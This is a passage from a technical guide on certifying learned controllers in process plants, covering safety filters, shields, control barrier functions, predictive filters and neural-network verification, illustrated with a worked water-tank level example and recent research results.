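Stop commands are exempt from all these checks. A stop goes through even if the state is unknown or the store is unreachable, and it cancels earlier commands that are still waiting. In one test, 238 of 330 resume commands went out after the stop without this cancellation, and none did with it. The plant has to assign commands to the "stop" class itself, and a resume command mistakenly assigned to it would bypass every check.

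The 100 ms gap hardly matters for the tank's level, because the liquid rises only 1 mm in that time. But some conditions change instantly, such as when an operator pauses the machine or opens a hatch, and a correct command can then become dangerous within 100 ms. Longer waits are worse. In a production log from a job shop, the machine's state changed within an hour of the decision in 5% to 43% of cases, depending on how the plant schedules its work.

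When the planner left out the condition about the line state and no operator rule supplied it, every command went through after a pause. This failure illustrates the warning from D'Agati and colleagues that their results do not certify safety. Their controllers were also software without physical inputs or outputs, and the researchers leave limits on force, collision zones and emergency stops to the PLC or a separate safety controller.

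## Enforcing the constraints with a safety filter

A version check in the PLC stops commands based on an outdated state, but a command based on the current state can still be wrong. A safety filter checks each command from the learned controller against the state of the plant and replaces unsafe ones. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual aim as minimal intervention, which means leaving safe commands unchanged and making the smallest correction to unsafe ones that meets the constraints.

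A filter can be much easier to certify than the network behind it because, as with a high-level trip, nobody has to understand the network. The proof shows that the level stays at or below 2.70 m whatever command arrives, so it still holds after the network is retrained. It also covers the training period, which is useful because, according to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), process plants typically need their limits to hold at every step, both during and after learning.

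The filter can make the tank's independent high-level switch act less often, but it does not replace that switch and the second inlet valve. It relies on the same gauge and valve as the learned controller, so it fails when either fails. An owner who wants to count the filter as a safety function has to develop it as one, including its sensor and valve.

### States beyond rescue

Most filters start from a model of one control cycle,

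x' = f(x, u, w).

Here x is the current state of the plant, u is the command, and x' is the state one cycle later. The disturbance w stands for everything that the controller does not choose, such as the pressure in the inlet pipe. Engineers do not know w in advance, but they state a set W that contains all its possible values. Four more sets follow from the model:

- The safe set S contains the states that meet the limit, so h(x) ≥ 0.
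- The reachable set R(x, u) contains every state that can follow x under the command u, for any w in W. Repeating the step from each of these states gives the reachable set for longer times.
- An invariant set C lies inside S, and for each state x in C there is at least one command u with R(x, u) ⊆ C.
- The safe commands at x are those with R(x, u) ⊆ C.

The filter must check that the next state lies in C, because a state in S may already be one from which no action can keep the system within the limit. Suppose the tank's level is 2.68 m with the inlet valve fully open. One more cycle raises it to 2.69 m at most, which is within the limit, so a check against S alone lets the valve stay open. But if the level reaches 2.69 m, inflow adds another 5 cm while the valve closes, and the level ends at 2.74 m, above the limit.

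To describe such states, the model needs the valve's opening v, from 0 for shut to 1 for fully open, as well as the level L. Closing from v takes 10v seconds. The level rises at half its initial speed on average during that time, so the total rise is

0.01v × ½ × 10v = 0.05v² metres.

If the valve starts to close now, the level will therefore peak at no more than P = L + 0.05v². The states with P ≤ 2.70 form an invariant set, because the command "close" keeps the tank's state inside it.

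For a plant without such a formula, a program can find the set by elimination. It starts with the whole safe set, deletes every state from which no command keeps the plant inside, and repeats this on what remains until nothing changes. At the tank, the highest remaining level with a fully open valve falls from 2.70 m to 2.65 m over ten passes, one for each second the valve needs to close, and then stays there. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a probabilistic version of this procedure.

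Hamilton–Jacobi reachability serves the same purpose for continuous systems by solving a partial differential equation to compute reachable sets. Yin and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points and one with six needs a trillion.

### The 2.62 m rule and its proof

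In every control cycle, the tank's filter passes the learned controller's valve command only if the gauge reads at most 2.62 m. Otherwise it commands the valve to close. The 2.62 m threshold is the 2.70 m limit minus margins for gauge error, the delay of one control cycle and the time the valve takes to close.

The proof shows by induction over control cycles that P never exceeds 2.70 m, which is enough because L is never greater than P.

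We assume that P ≤ 2.70 at the start, as when the valve is shut and the level is below the limit. Now suppose P ≤ 2.70 at the beginning of some cycle.

If the gauge reads at most 2.62 m, the true level is at most 2.64 m. Whatever the controller does, the level is at most 2.65 m one second later. Even a fully open valve adds at most 0.05 m, so P is at most 2.70 m.

If the gauge reads more than 2.62 m, the valve closes. The level then rises by at most 0.01v metres a second. Since v falls by 0.1 a second, the term 0.05v² falls by 0.01v metres a second, which is enough to offset the rise in level. P therefore does not rise, and it is still at most 2.70 m at the end of the cycle.

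The argument also covers a controller that reopens the valve halfway through a closure, since P takes account of the valve's opening at each moment. In the worst case the level reaches exactly 2.70 m, so the rule leaves no margin for anything missing from this list of assumptions:

| Assumption | One way it fails |
|---|---|
| Liquid enters only through this valve, at no more than 0.02 m³/s | A crew fits a larger pump or a bypass |
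| The surface area is 2 m² at every relevant height | A heating coil near the top takes up part of the surface |
| Only inflow and outflow change the volume | The liquid expands or foams |
| The valve starts to close at once, closes steadily within 10 s and then stops the flow | It jams |
| Inflow is proportional to the valve's opening | A half-shut valve still lets most of the flow through |
| The gauge is within 2 cm of the true level | It sticks |
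| Each reading is fresh | A message arrives late, which calls for a lower threshold |
| The filter runs every second, and nothing overrides its command | A technician forces the valve open by hand |
| P ≤ 2.70 at the start | The controller restarts at 2.68 m with the valve open |
| The PLC code makes the same comparison as the proof | Someone enters the threshold in the wrong unit |

The assumption about volume is easy to overlook in a heated tank. Water expands by about 2.7% between 20 and 80 °C. At a level of 2.62 m, that adds 7 cm with the inlet shut, which is more than the gauge and valve margins allow. The 2.62 m threshold is therefore right for liquid that arrives close to its final temperature, but an owner who fills the tank with cold water and then heats it has to subtract the expansion too.

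### Switching to a verified fallback

The tank's rule is a small example of the Simplex architecture, which Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, describe as a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified controller as a fallback. Engineers supply the fallback, an invariant set in which they have proved it safe, and a test of whether the next command could take the plant out of that set. If it could, the fallback acts instead. The whole system is safe because the fallback always starts from a state that its proof covers. The computation needed at runtime can be as little as one comparison per cycle.

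Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the same pattern for a train that must stop before a point e. With position x, speed v, acceleration A, braking rate B and a control cycle of at most T seconds, the train may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e.

The first three terms give the train's position after one more cycle of acceleration, and the last gives its stopping distance from there. At 20 m/s, with A = 0.5 m/s², B = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s, the train needs 230 m of clear track to keep accelerating. With 150 m left, it has not yet passed e but cannot stop before it, because braking from 20 m/s takes 200 m. The invariant is x + v²/2B ≤ e, which serves the same purpose as P ≤ 2.70 for the tank. Engineers can check the proof with KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

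A common mistake is to switch to the backup controller at the limit instead of before it. In the Darmstadt heating network, the old rule-based control took over when the temperature left its permitted range, so it could only end a violation that had already begun. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) divides the permitted control error into a safe region, where a learned controller may act, and a critical region, where a plain feedback controller takes over before the error reaches its limit.

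Switching can also wear out equipment. If the level hovers around 2.62 m, gauge noise makes the tank's valve start to close and reopen every few seconds. The usual fix is to return control to the AI controller only at a lower reading, such as 2.55 m. The proof still holds because it allows the filter to close the valve at any time.

### Shields from temporal logic

A shield can also enforce rules that depend on past events, such as keeping the valve shut after a trip until an operator resets it. Much of the reinforcement-learning literature uses "shield" for any safety filter, but the original construction starts from a temporal-logic formula and a finite-state model of the plant. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) credits this construction to Alshiekh and colleagues (2018).

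The method works only for formulas whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) explains how a small automaton can then recognise every violating sequence. For the reset rule, the automaton has the states "normal", "tripped" and "violated". A program pairs each state of the plant with each state of the automaton, marks the pairs that contain "violated" as unsafe, and runs the elimination procedure on the rest. This produces a table of allowed commands for each remaining pair. During operation the shield only updates the automaton and looks up the command, so nearly all the computation is done beforehand.

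The grid's step size affects both the size of the shield's table and how much the model overestimates the rise in level. Dividing the tank's height into 1 cm steps and the valve's travel into 11 positions gives 3,300 plant states, or 6,600 table entries when each state is paired with "normal" and "tripped". A sound model has to round every level up, so any rise within a second counts as at least 1 cm, and the 5 cm rise during the ten seconds of closing counts as 10 cm. With 1 mm steps, that rise counts as 5.5 cm, but the table has 66,000 entries. A joint shield for two such tanks would need more than four billion entries.

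*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes two guarantees of these classical shields. A plant that starts in a safe state never reaches a bad one, and the shield never blocks a controller that already meets the specification. Both hold only within the finite model. Goodall and Belardinelli add that engineers often build this model from a pessimistic view of the plant, which restricts shields to known environments or simple specifications. The approach seems better suited to doors, conveyors and batch steps, which have few states, than to levels and temperatures.

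### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the grid by turning the margin h(x) into a speed limit for approaching the boundary. The command must satisfy

h(x') ≥ (1 − γ)h(x)

for every disturbance in W, where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. The plant may thus use up at most the fraction γ of its remaining margin in one cycle. After k cycles the margin is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, which never becomes negative.

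Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) does this for a spacecraft that must not point at certain parts of the sky. It tightens the condition to allow for disturbances and for movement between samples, since checking once per cycle can miss a brief violation between checks.

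A poor choice of h can make the filter fail when it is most needed. With h = 2.70 − L, a tank at 2.695 m with an open valve has a positive margin, but the level will exceed the limit within a second even after an immediate close command. No command meets the condition, so the optimisation has no solution. Choosing h = 2.70 − L − 0.05v² avoids this, because closing the valve never reduces h.

The value of γ determines how early the filter intervenes. Ignoring gauge error, γ = 1 lets the valve stay fully open up to 2.64 m, the same threshold as the 2.62 m rule without its 2 cm allowance for gauge error. With γ = 0.05, the filter begins to throttle at 2.45 m and brings the level up to the limit gradually. This is gentler on the valve but slows the filling of the last 20 cm or so.

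Running the filter takes little computation, usually one small optimisation per cycle. Finding a valid function is harder, and Yin and colleagues say it takes considerable manual effort and restrictive assumptions. Software can fit a neural network to serve as h, but *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out that, for one such package, someone has to verify the result separately.

### Predictive filters that keep a backup plan

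Given the current state and the proposed command û, a predictive filter searches for a sequence of commands u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that keeps the predicted plant within its limits for N cycles and leaves its state in a small terminal set. Of these sequences, it chooses one whose first command u₀ is as close as possible to û, and it applies only u₀. This method doesn't require a formula for the whole invariant set.

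The remaining commands are the backup plan. In the next cycle, the filter searches for a new sequence. If it finds none, the rest of the old one is still valid. The terminal set must be invariant so that the plan can continue indefinitely after its last command. If the first search succeeds, and either the prediction is correct or the plan allows for every disturbance in W, the plant never runs out of safe commands.

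For the tank, the terminal set is "valve shut, level at most 2.70 m", and the plan needs eleven cycles, one for the proposed command and ten to close the valve. Suppose an engineer shortens the plan to five cycles and drops the terminal set to save computing time. With the valve fully open and the level at 2.658 m, the filter allows one more open cycle, because if the valve closes during the other four, the level only reaches 2.70 m by the end of the plan. In the next cycle, no five-cycle plan meets the limit, and the level ends at 2.718 m even if the valve starts closing at once.

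Yin and colleagues compared three filters in simulations, including one of a laboratory process with four connected tanks. The first was a conventional predictive filter with a model of the plant. The other two, which learned by trial and error, were an ordinary neural network and a network with the structure of the predictive filter's optimisation but learned coefficients in place of the model. Each test consisted of 100 runs of 100 steps, and none of the filters let a tank violate its limits. The table also shows how far each filter changed the proposed commands, measured as a sum of squared differences.

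| Proposed commands | Unsafe steps without a filter | Change by model-based filter | Change by ordinary network | Change by structured network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with moderate noise (mean 1) | 41.02% | 3.96 | 38.39 | 15.47 |
| Controller with strong noise (mean 5) | 49.14% | 9.26 | 54.85 | 25.27 |
| Pumping at full rate for 50 steps, then none | 93.63% | 62.01 | 55.62 | 60.73 |

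On the tanks, the conventional filter was just as safe as Yin and colleagues' structured network and intervened much less under noise, although they present the network as the better filter overall. The network's clear advantage there is speed, since it needs about 21,500 arithmetic operations per step and the conventional filter needs 2.6 million. This difference hardly matters for a process with a one-second cycle unless the PLC is very small.

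The conventional filter did badly elsewhere. On a cart that balances a pole, it used a linear approximation of a nonlinear system. In one tracking test, the share of unsafe steps rose from 23% without the filter to 68% with it. In the hardest tests, its solver found no solution. This also happened on a simple linear system, where a proper terminal set and a safe start should have prevented it. That suggests a weakness in this implementation rather than in predictive filters generally. If the solver fails or runs late, a filter for a real plant should continue with the stored plan.

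Zero violations in 100 runs means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of such runs would contain one. To support a stronger claim, Yin and colleagues derive a mathematical certificate for the learned filter. Although the filter learns without a model, checking the certificate requires a known linear model of the plant. The certificate also assumes that the optimisation runs until it converges, whereas they found about ten iterations enough in practice. They don't report computing the certificate for any of the test systems, so the absence of violations in those tests doesn't prove that the filter will always prevent them.

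### Guarantees with a probability attached

The tank's proof is absolute because the inflow has a hard upper bound, but many disturbances have no such bound. Reed and Lahijanian point out that if random noise can take arbitrarily large values, the probability of staying inside a bounded set forever is zero. In that case, a filter can only guarantee that violations are rare over a stated period.

The tank's controller runs through 86,400 cycles a day. If each cycle carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is about 8% in a day and over 90% in a month. To keep the total risk below 1% for a year, each cycle could carry a risk of only about three in ten billion. Goodall and Belardinelli give each step its own risk allowance and keep the sum of all allowances below the permitted total. For unlimited operation, the allowances have to shrink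 towards zero, so the filter becomes stricter the longer the plant runs.

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent example of a safety filter for process plants. The team, from ABB and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, simulated three connected water tanks whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. The filter combines a linear model of the tanks with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that supplies an error band with each prediction. The Gaussian process learns how the tanks' actual behaviour differs from the linear model. The filter passes a command if it would move the tanks towards their operating point for every behaviour within the band.

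With the filter, the levels stayed within the limits for about 2,000 seconds of experiments, whereas one level dipped to 44.8% without it. This was a mild test of the filter, because the unfiltered controller's target was 45.2%, just above the 45% lower limit, and the level fell only 0.2 points below that limit.

The method's assumptions are a better guide to where it will work than the absence of violations. The linear model must be good enough to stabilise the process, the error in the measured state must have a known bound, and the error bands must be wide enough to contain the true value. For one tank, a common type of Gaussian process produced 95% bands that contained the true value only 54% of the time. On a simpler test system, the bands covered 37% of the test points in the first three rounds of learning. No violation occurred in those rounds either, although the bands were too narrow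 for the guarantee to apply.

The optimisation may also relax its safety condition, at a penalty, when no command meets it. This keeps the program running, but the guarantee applies only when the relaxation is zero, so a plant should switch to the fallback at any other value. Tonini and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee concerns single steps and does not account for accumulated risk. They used a risk level of 6%. If that applies to each one-second step, the risks add up to more than 100% after 17 seconds. They have not yet tested the method on hardware.

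A shield also cannot always enforce a probabilistic limit without interfering with acceptable controllers, as Heck and colleagues prove with a small example. Suppose a plant runs recipe A or recipe B with equal probability, and its owner accepts a failure in at most half of all runs. Under each recipe, the controller can choose a safe action or one that always causes a failure. A controller that takes the bad action under only one recipe meets the limit, but one that takes it under both always fails. When the plant runs recipe A, the shield cannot observe what the controller would have done under B. If the shield permits the bad action, it may let through a controller that always fails, and if it blocks the action, it may interfere with an acceptable controller that fails only under A.

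Designers have to give up one of these properties, and with some popular shields they give up safety. Heck and colleagues show that δ-shields, which block an action only if it raises the risk by more than a chosen factor, do not guarantee a limit on the total risk, because many small increases can add up. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove such a limit for both training and use. Their method adds the remaining risk allowance to the state and makes the controller divide it among the possible next states, but it requires known probabilities for all safety-relevant behaviour.

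Filters learned entirely from data usually come with weaker guarantees. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that adapts to changes in friction or mass, but its analysis bounds only the average rate of violations. At an average of 0.1%, the tank could violate its constraints in 86 cycles a day. Hashimoto and colleagues prove their method for a fixed set of states, then describe repeatedly updating it during operation as a practical template that the proof does not cover. An assessor should check whether a supplier intends to install the fixed version or the updated one.

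### Wrong models, blocked commands and dependence on the filter

Every guarantee in this area relies on a model, so the most serious objection is that a filter with a wrong model can do harm, as it did with the cart and pole. One answer is to make the bound W generous. Another, from Feng and colleagues, is to write the proof in terms of unknown quantities and let the filter tighten its estimates of them during operation. The proof must show that better estimates can add states to the safe set but never remove them.

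If measurements at the tank established that the inflow never exceeds 0.012 m³/s, the level would rise at most 0.6 cm in one cycle and 3 cm during closing, so the threshold could go up to 2.644 m. This would gain 2.4 cm of level but make the filter depend on the pump staying as it is, which looks like a poor trade for this tank. A tighter bound based on measurements could be worthwhile for a train on an unfamiliar slope, where the alternative is to brake far too early everywhere. A generous fixed bound also needs attention when someone changes the pump, but it gives up less safety margin beforehand.

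The second complaint is that filters block useful commands. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) notes that methods which allow for every possible disturbance can restrict a system unnecessarily. How much a filter blocks depends heavily on its design. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, Pflueger and Everett (2025) tested a filter that relies only on a simulator and accepts a command if it can find a way back to an earlier state. In 300,000 short simulated drives among obstacles, the filter wrongly rejected 264,064 safe commands when it had to return very close to the earlier state, and 27,974 when the tolerance was twice as wide. It accepted no unsafe commands in either test. The method assumes that a system cannot return from an unsafe state, so it would not work for the tank, where liquid above 2.70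 m can drain away.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls it a common misconception that filtering limits the performance a learned controller can reach. This is persuasive for a filter built on the largest possible invariant set, since it blocks only commands that no safe controller could use. A filter built on a smaller set does reduce performance. The tank loses 8 cm, or 3%, of its permitted level, and better equipment would recover more of that than better mathematics. For example, a valve that closes in two seconds instead of ten would raise the threshold to 2.66 m.

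A last objection is that if a filter corrects every bad command during training, the controller may never learn to avoid such commands, because it receives the same reward whether it stops filling at 2.50 m itself or relies on the filter to stop it. Adding the filter only after training can cause a different problem. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) observe in *CBF-RL* that a controller with no knowledge of the filter can behave too cautiously once the two work together. They filter the commands during training and also reward the controller for choosing safer ones itself. Their humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running.

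The training method is worth copying in a plant, but the filter should stay in place after training because the safety proof does not hold without it. Penalising each correction during training, as Yin and colleagues do when they train the filter itself, encourages the controller to stay well away from the threshold. In operation, the PLC can count how often the filter overrides a command. If a tank's filter acts once a month, the controller has learned the limit. If it acts every few minutes, the filter is effectively controlling the level, and the tank is much more likely to be nearly full when a gauge sticks.

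## Verifying the learned controller itself

A safety filter removes the need to understand the network, but it needs a safe action to switch to. Some plants have no known safe action, such as those where a learned controller steadies a reaction that no simpler controller can hold. A filter is also of little use if it overrides the network every few minutes. Where the network itself performs the safety function, as on the driverless harvester, the filter has no independent measurement to check against. In these cases, engineers have to prove properties of the network itself.

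The proof can cover the network alone or the network together with the plant. A property of the network alone links inputs to outputs, for example "for every level reading from 0 to 0.50 m, the heater command is off". A property of the network and plant together describes behaviour over time, for example "the heater is never on while the liquid stands at or below 0.50 m". An assessor ultimately needs the second kind, but current tools are much better at proving the first.

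### A heater network small enough to check by hand

Suppose that a small network controls the tank's heater. It takes the level z in metres and computes

u = ReLU(z + 0.1) − ReLU(z + 0.2) + ReLU(z − 0.5).

The heater is on when u > 0. ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Each of the three terms is one neuron.

For z between 0 and 0.5, the first two neurons are active and the third outputs zero, so u = (z + 0.1) − (z + 0.2) = −0.1 and the heater is off. Above 0.5, the third neuron adds z − 0.5, which makes u = z − 0.6, so the heater comes on only when z exceeds 0.60 m.

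A network of several hundred neurons is too large to simplify this way, so verification tools calculate bounds on its output instead. The simplest method calculates an interval for each neuron's output. For z from 0 to 0.5, the first neuron's output lies between 0.1 and 0.6, the second's lies between 0.2 and 0.7, and the third's is 0. The upper bound on u is then 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which does not rule out that the heater is on.

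The bound u ≤ 0.4 is true but loose, because it combines z = 0.5 in the first neuron with z = 0 in the second, and z cannot take both values at once. The calculated range is therefore an over-approximation, which contains every output the network can produce and some that it cannot. The network is safe if the whole range is safe, but the result is "unknown" if any part of the range is unsafe.

Splitting the input range tightens the bound. On a piece of width w, the intervals give u ≤ w − 0.1. Five pieces of width 0.1 therefore give u ≤ 0 on each piece, which proves that the heater is off over the whole range.

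Branch and bound automates this. The tool calculates a bound, splits the range if the bound is inconclusive, and sets aside each part it proves safe. It also tries individual inputs, since a single input with u > 0 disproves the property. A tool that always cuts ranges in half would need eight pieces for the heater and calculate 15 bounds in total.

Splitting each input's range into five would divide the input space of a ten-input network into almost ten million pieces. Better tools store each bound as a formula in the inputs. For the heater, z cancels and u = −0.1 follows without any splitting. When splitting is still needed, these tools split mainly on neurons that could be either active or inactive. The number of combinations doubles with each such neuron, and no known method avoids this growth in the worst case.

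The proof's range also has to extend to a reading of 0.52 m because of the gauge error. At that reading, u = −0.08 and the heater is still off.

### Results for networks alone

An annual competition measures the progress of such tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and a main track of 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The limits averaged between 20 seconds and 20 minutes, depending on the benchmark. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines formula bounds with branch and bound, solved 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The main track had 24 benchmarks, up from 16 a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

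The 94% is not the chance that a tool can verify a given plant's network. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and many of the problems are fairly easy, since an intentionally minimal tool solved 46% of them. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems involve changing only a single pixel of one image.

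The benchmark closest to a plant controller is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons. When researchers first verified them, some properties took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, the benchmark's time limit was 116 seconds per property.

An assessor should also ask how reliable the verifier is. Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did this once, and the fourth-placed tool did it 94 times. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool with no recorded errors may therefore still have given false proofs. Ladner and colleagues list a long-term goal of having tools output proofs that a separate, much simpler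 program could check.

### Network and plant together

Closed-loop reachability alternates between the network and a model of the plant. The tool starts with a set of possible states and bounds the commands the network can give for them. Then it bounds the states the plant can reach under those commands by the next control cycle, and repeats the process from there. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the property holds for every cycle the tool has calculated.

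For the tank's heater, checking one cycle is enough. The network turns the heater on only if the gauge reads more than 0.60 m, which means the liquid is above 0.58 m. The heater then stays on for one second. To reach 0.50 m in that time, the liquid would have to fall more than 8 cm, which would take an outflow of more than 0.16 m³/s, eight times the largest inflow. Nobody has measured the tank's maximum outflow, but it should be easy to show that it is lower than that.

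Most systems need many cycles, and the overestimate grows because each cycle starts from a set that is already too large. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on 23 problems from 12 systems. Of these problems, 21 were settled by at least one tool, 14 with a proof and 7 with a violation. The table shows a selection.

| System | Network | State variables | Control cycles | Result |
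|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 6 | 50 | All four tools proved it in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 3 layers of 64 | 12 | 50 | One tool proved it in 33 s and another in 58 minutes; a third failed |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 layers of 64 | 4 | 30 | Two tools proved it in 135 s and 412 s; a third failed |
| Same robot, trained on sets of states | 2 layers of 64 | 4 | 30 | All four tools proved it in 2 to 33 s |
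| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 | 4 | 40 | No tool settled it |

The two robot controllers are the same size, so the difference comes from training. The second was trained on sets of states instead of single states, which makes its output easier to bound. An owner who expects to need a proof should therefore choose a training method that makes the proof easier.

A controller may also be called "verified" for fewer starting states than the specification requires. The third tool did prove the quadrotor safe after its users narrowed each of six starting ranges by a factor of 100, leaving a trillionth of the original volume. The only proof for a cart that balances a pole covered 40% of each of four ranges, or 2.6% of the volume.

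Progress is slow. The verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025, although one tool became much faster, and its longest proof took 14 minutes instead of 40.

The proofs that cover a full set of starting states extend to at most 50 control cycles, which the tank completes in under a minute. A proof for unlimited operation has to show that the plant returns to a set of states the proof has already covered, or use a barrier function.

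### Neural networks as certificates

A barrier function extends a check of one step to all future time. For complicated systems, engineers often train a second network to serve as the barrier function B, alongside the controller. In contrast to a safety filter, which can choose any safe command, the proof must hold for the command that the controller actually gives. In the version used by Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, B must meet these conditions:

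- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- B(x') ≤ λB(x) for every state x that is not unsafe, where x' is the next state under the controller and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The last condition is the safety-filter condition with the sign reversed, so B never becomes positive and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

Training makes the conditions hold only at sampled states. A verifier then searches for a state that violates a condition. If it finds one, it adds that state to the training data and training continues. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists or when time runs out.

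Checking a certificate is harder than the usual network verification problem because the certificate's conditions must hold everywhere in the state space, not just near a few examples. The certificate benchmark in the 2026 network verification competition covers systems with two to six state variables and networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Its designers merged the controller, plant model and certificate into one network so that ordinary verification tools could check it.

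### Checking and repairing certificates during operation

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that, at each observation, calculates a region that must contain the system for a short time afterward. A verifier then checks the certificate's conditions only in that region. This can take far less computation than checking the whole state space in advance, because a grid over the whole space grows exponentially with the number of variables, unlike a grid along a single path.

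Let ε be the time between observations and h the warning time the plant needs. The monitor must look ahead by 2ε + h and finish each check within ε. For the tank, with ε = 1 s and 10 s to close the valve, the monitor would have to finish each check within 1 s and look ahead 12 s, during which the level can rise at most 12 cm.

Henzinger and colleagues report that the method added little overhead in a simulated satellite rendezvous. However, a warning is useful only if the plant has a safe fallback, so the method suits plants that have one and whose certificate is too large to verify in full.

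Lv and colleagues address certificates that a new obstacle has made outdated. Their method draws a box around the obstacle and leaves the controller and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it first tries to adjust only the certificate. If that fails, it adjusts the certificate and controller together, and as a last resort it retrains both for the box. A final check covers crossings into and out of the box, where a mismatch between the old and new certificates could allow unsafe behavior.

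The method succeeded on all four test systems, which had five new obstacles in total, and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases and was 17.3 times slower where it worked. The repaired controllers lost 16.2% of their reward on average. Five obstacles are a small sample, but the comparison is fairly convincing because it used the same tasks for both approaches.

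The plant needs other protection while the repair runs, because at full inflow the tank's level rises 30 cm in 30 seconds. The method also assumes the dynamics stay the same, so it could handle a new, lower level limit but not a larger pump.

### Model checking a trained policy

Some plants are better described by probabilities than by hard bounds. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) verified a network that decides how many units of blood platelets a blood bank should order each day. The tool starts from a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and order. It runs the network in each state that the network's decisions can lead to. This produces a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no remaining choices, which a model checker uses to compute the probability of any specified event.

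A small example from the same paper shows the calculation. In the first state, action A leads to the goal with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7. Action B leads to failure with probability 0.6 and to the second state with probability 0.4. From the second state, the system fails with probability 0.2 and otherwise reaches the goal. A network that chooses A therefore fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and one that chooses B fails with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.

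The platelet network had a 2.9% chance of running out of stock within 200 steps and a 1.1% chance of filling the store completely. Gross could also replace one kind of order with another and recompute the risk without retraining. Swapping medium-large orders for smaller ones hardly changed either probability, because the network placed those orders only when stock was ample.

These probabilities are exact for the model, but the model's own probabilities come from estimates of demand. The method also gives a probability rather than a pass or fail, so someone still has to decide whether 2.9% is tolerable. It fits batch scheduling or the stock of a raw material, where the states are countable. For a continuous level, engineers would have to divide the range into steps and justify the probabilities of moving between them.

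### Gaps between the proof and the plant

Most verification methods calculate with exact real numbers, but computers round. With five pieces, the proof for the heater gives exactly u ≤ 0. A tool that accounts for rounding rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down, so its upper bound on u can come out slightly above zero, and the proof then fails. Six pieces give u ≤ −0.017, which leaves enough room for rounding. Specifications should include such a margin, for example by requiring u ≤ −0.01.

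Rounding can also make two contradictory answers look right. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that counted as violations only because a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it. In 2026, a counterexample could refute another tool's proof only if it violated the property with no tolerance when checked in a fixed reference program. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program rounds too, so borderline cases may still give different results on other equipment.

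A larger error arises when the plant runs a different network from the verified one. Suppose an engineer saves memory by rounding the heater network's three constants to the nearest multiple of 0.15. The first two become 0.15 and cancel, the third becomes −0.45, and the heater now comes on above 0.45 m. Such rounding is unusually coarse, but the proof for the original network would not reveal the error. Mixing up units has a similar effect. If the gauge sends a percentage, the network receives z = 10 at a level of 0.30 m and turns the heater on.

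The remedy is to verify the exact file that the controller loads, including the input scaling. The competition's new specification format can describe several networks in one property, so engineers can also use a tool to check whether the outputs of the original and compressed networks ever differ by more than a stated amount.

Plant models are the weakest part of the closed-loop results. In the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, the aircraft model sets both mass and gravity to 1 and has no separate model of the air, and the pendulum models have no friction. None of the 12 systems is a process plant. In the network competition, one benchmark replaces a drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. A proof about that substitute applies to the drone only if someone bounds the difference between the two.

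How often a controller updates its command can change the verification result. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller met its specification when the controller updated its command every 0.05 s. A fourth tool modeled the updates as continuous and found a violation.

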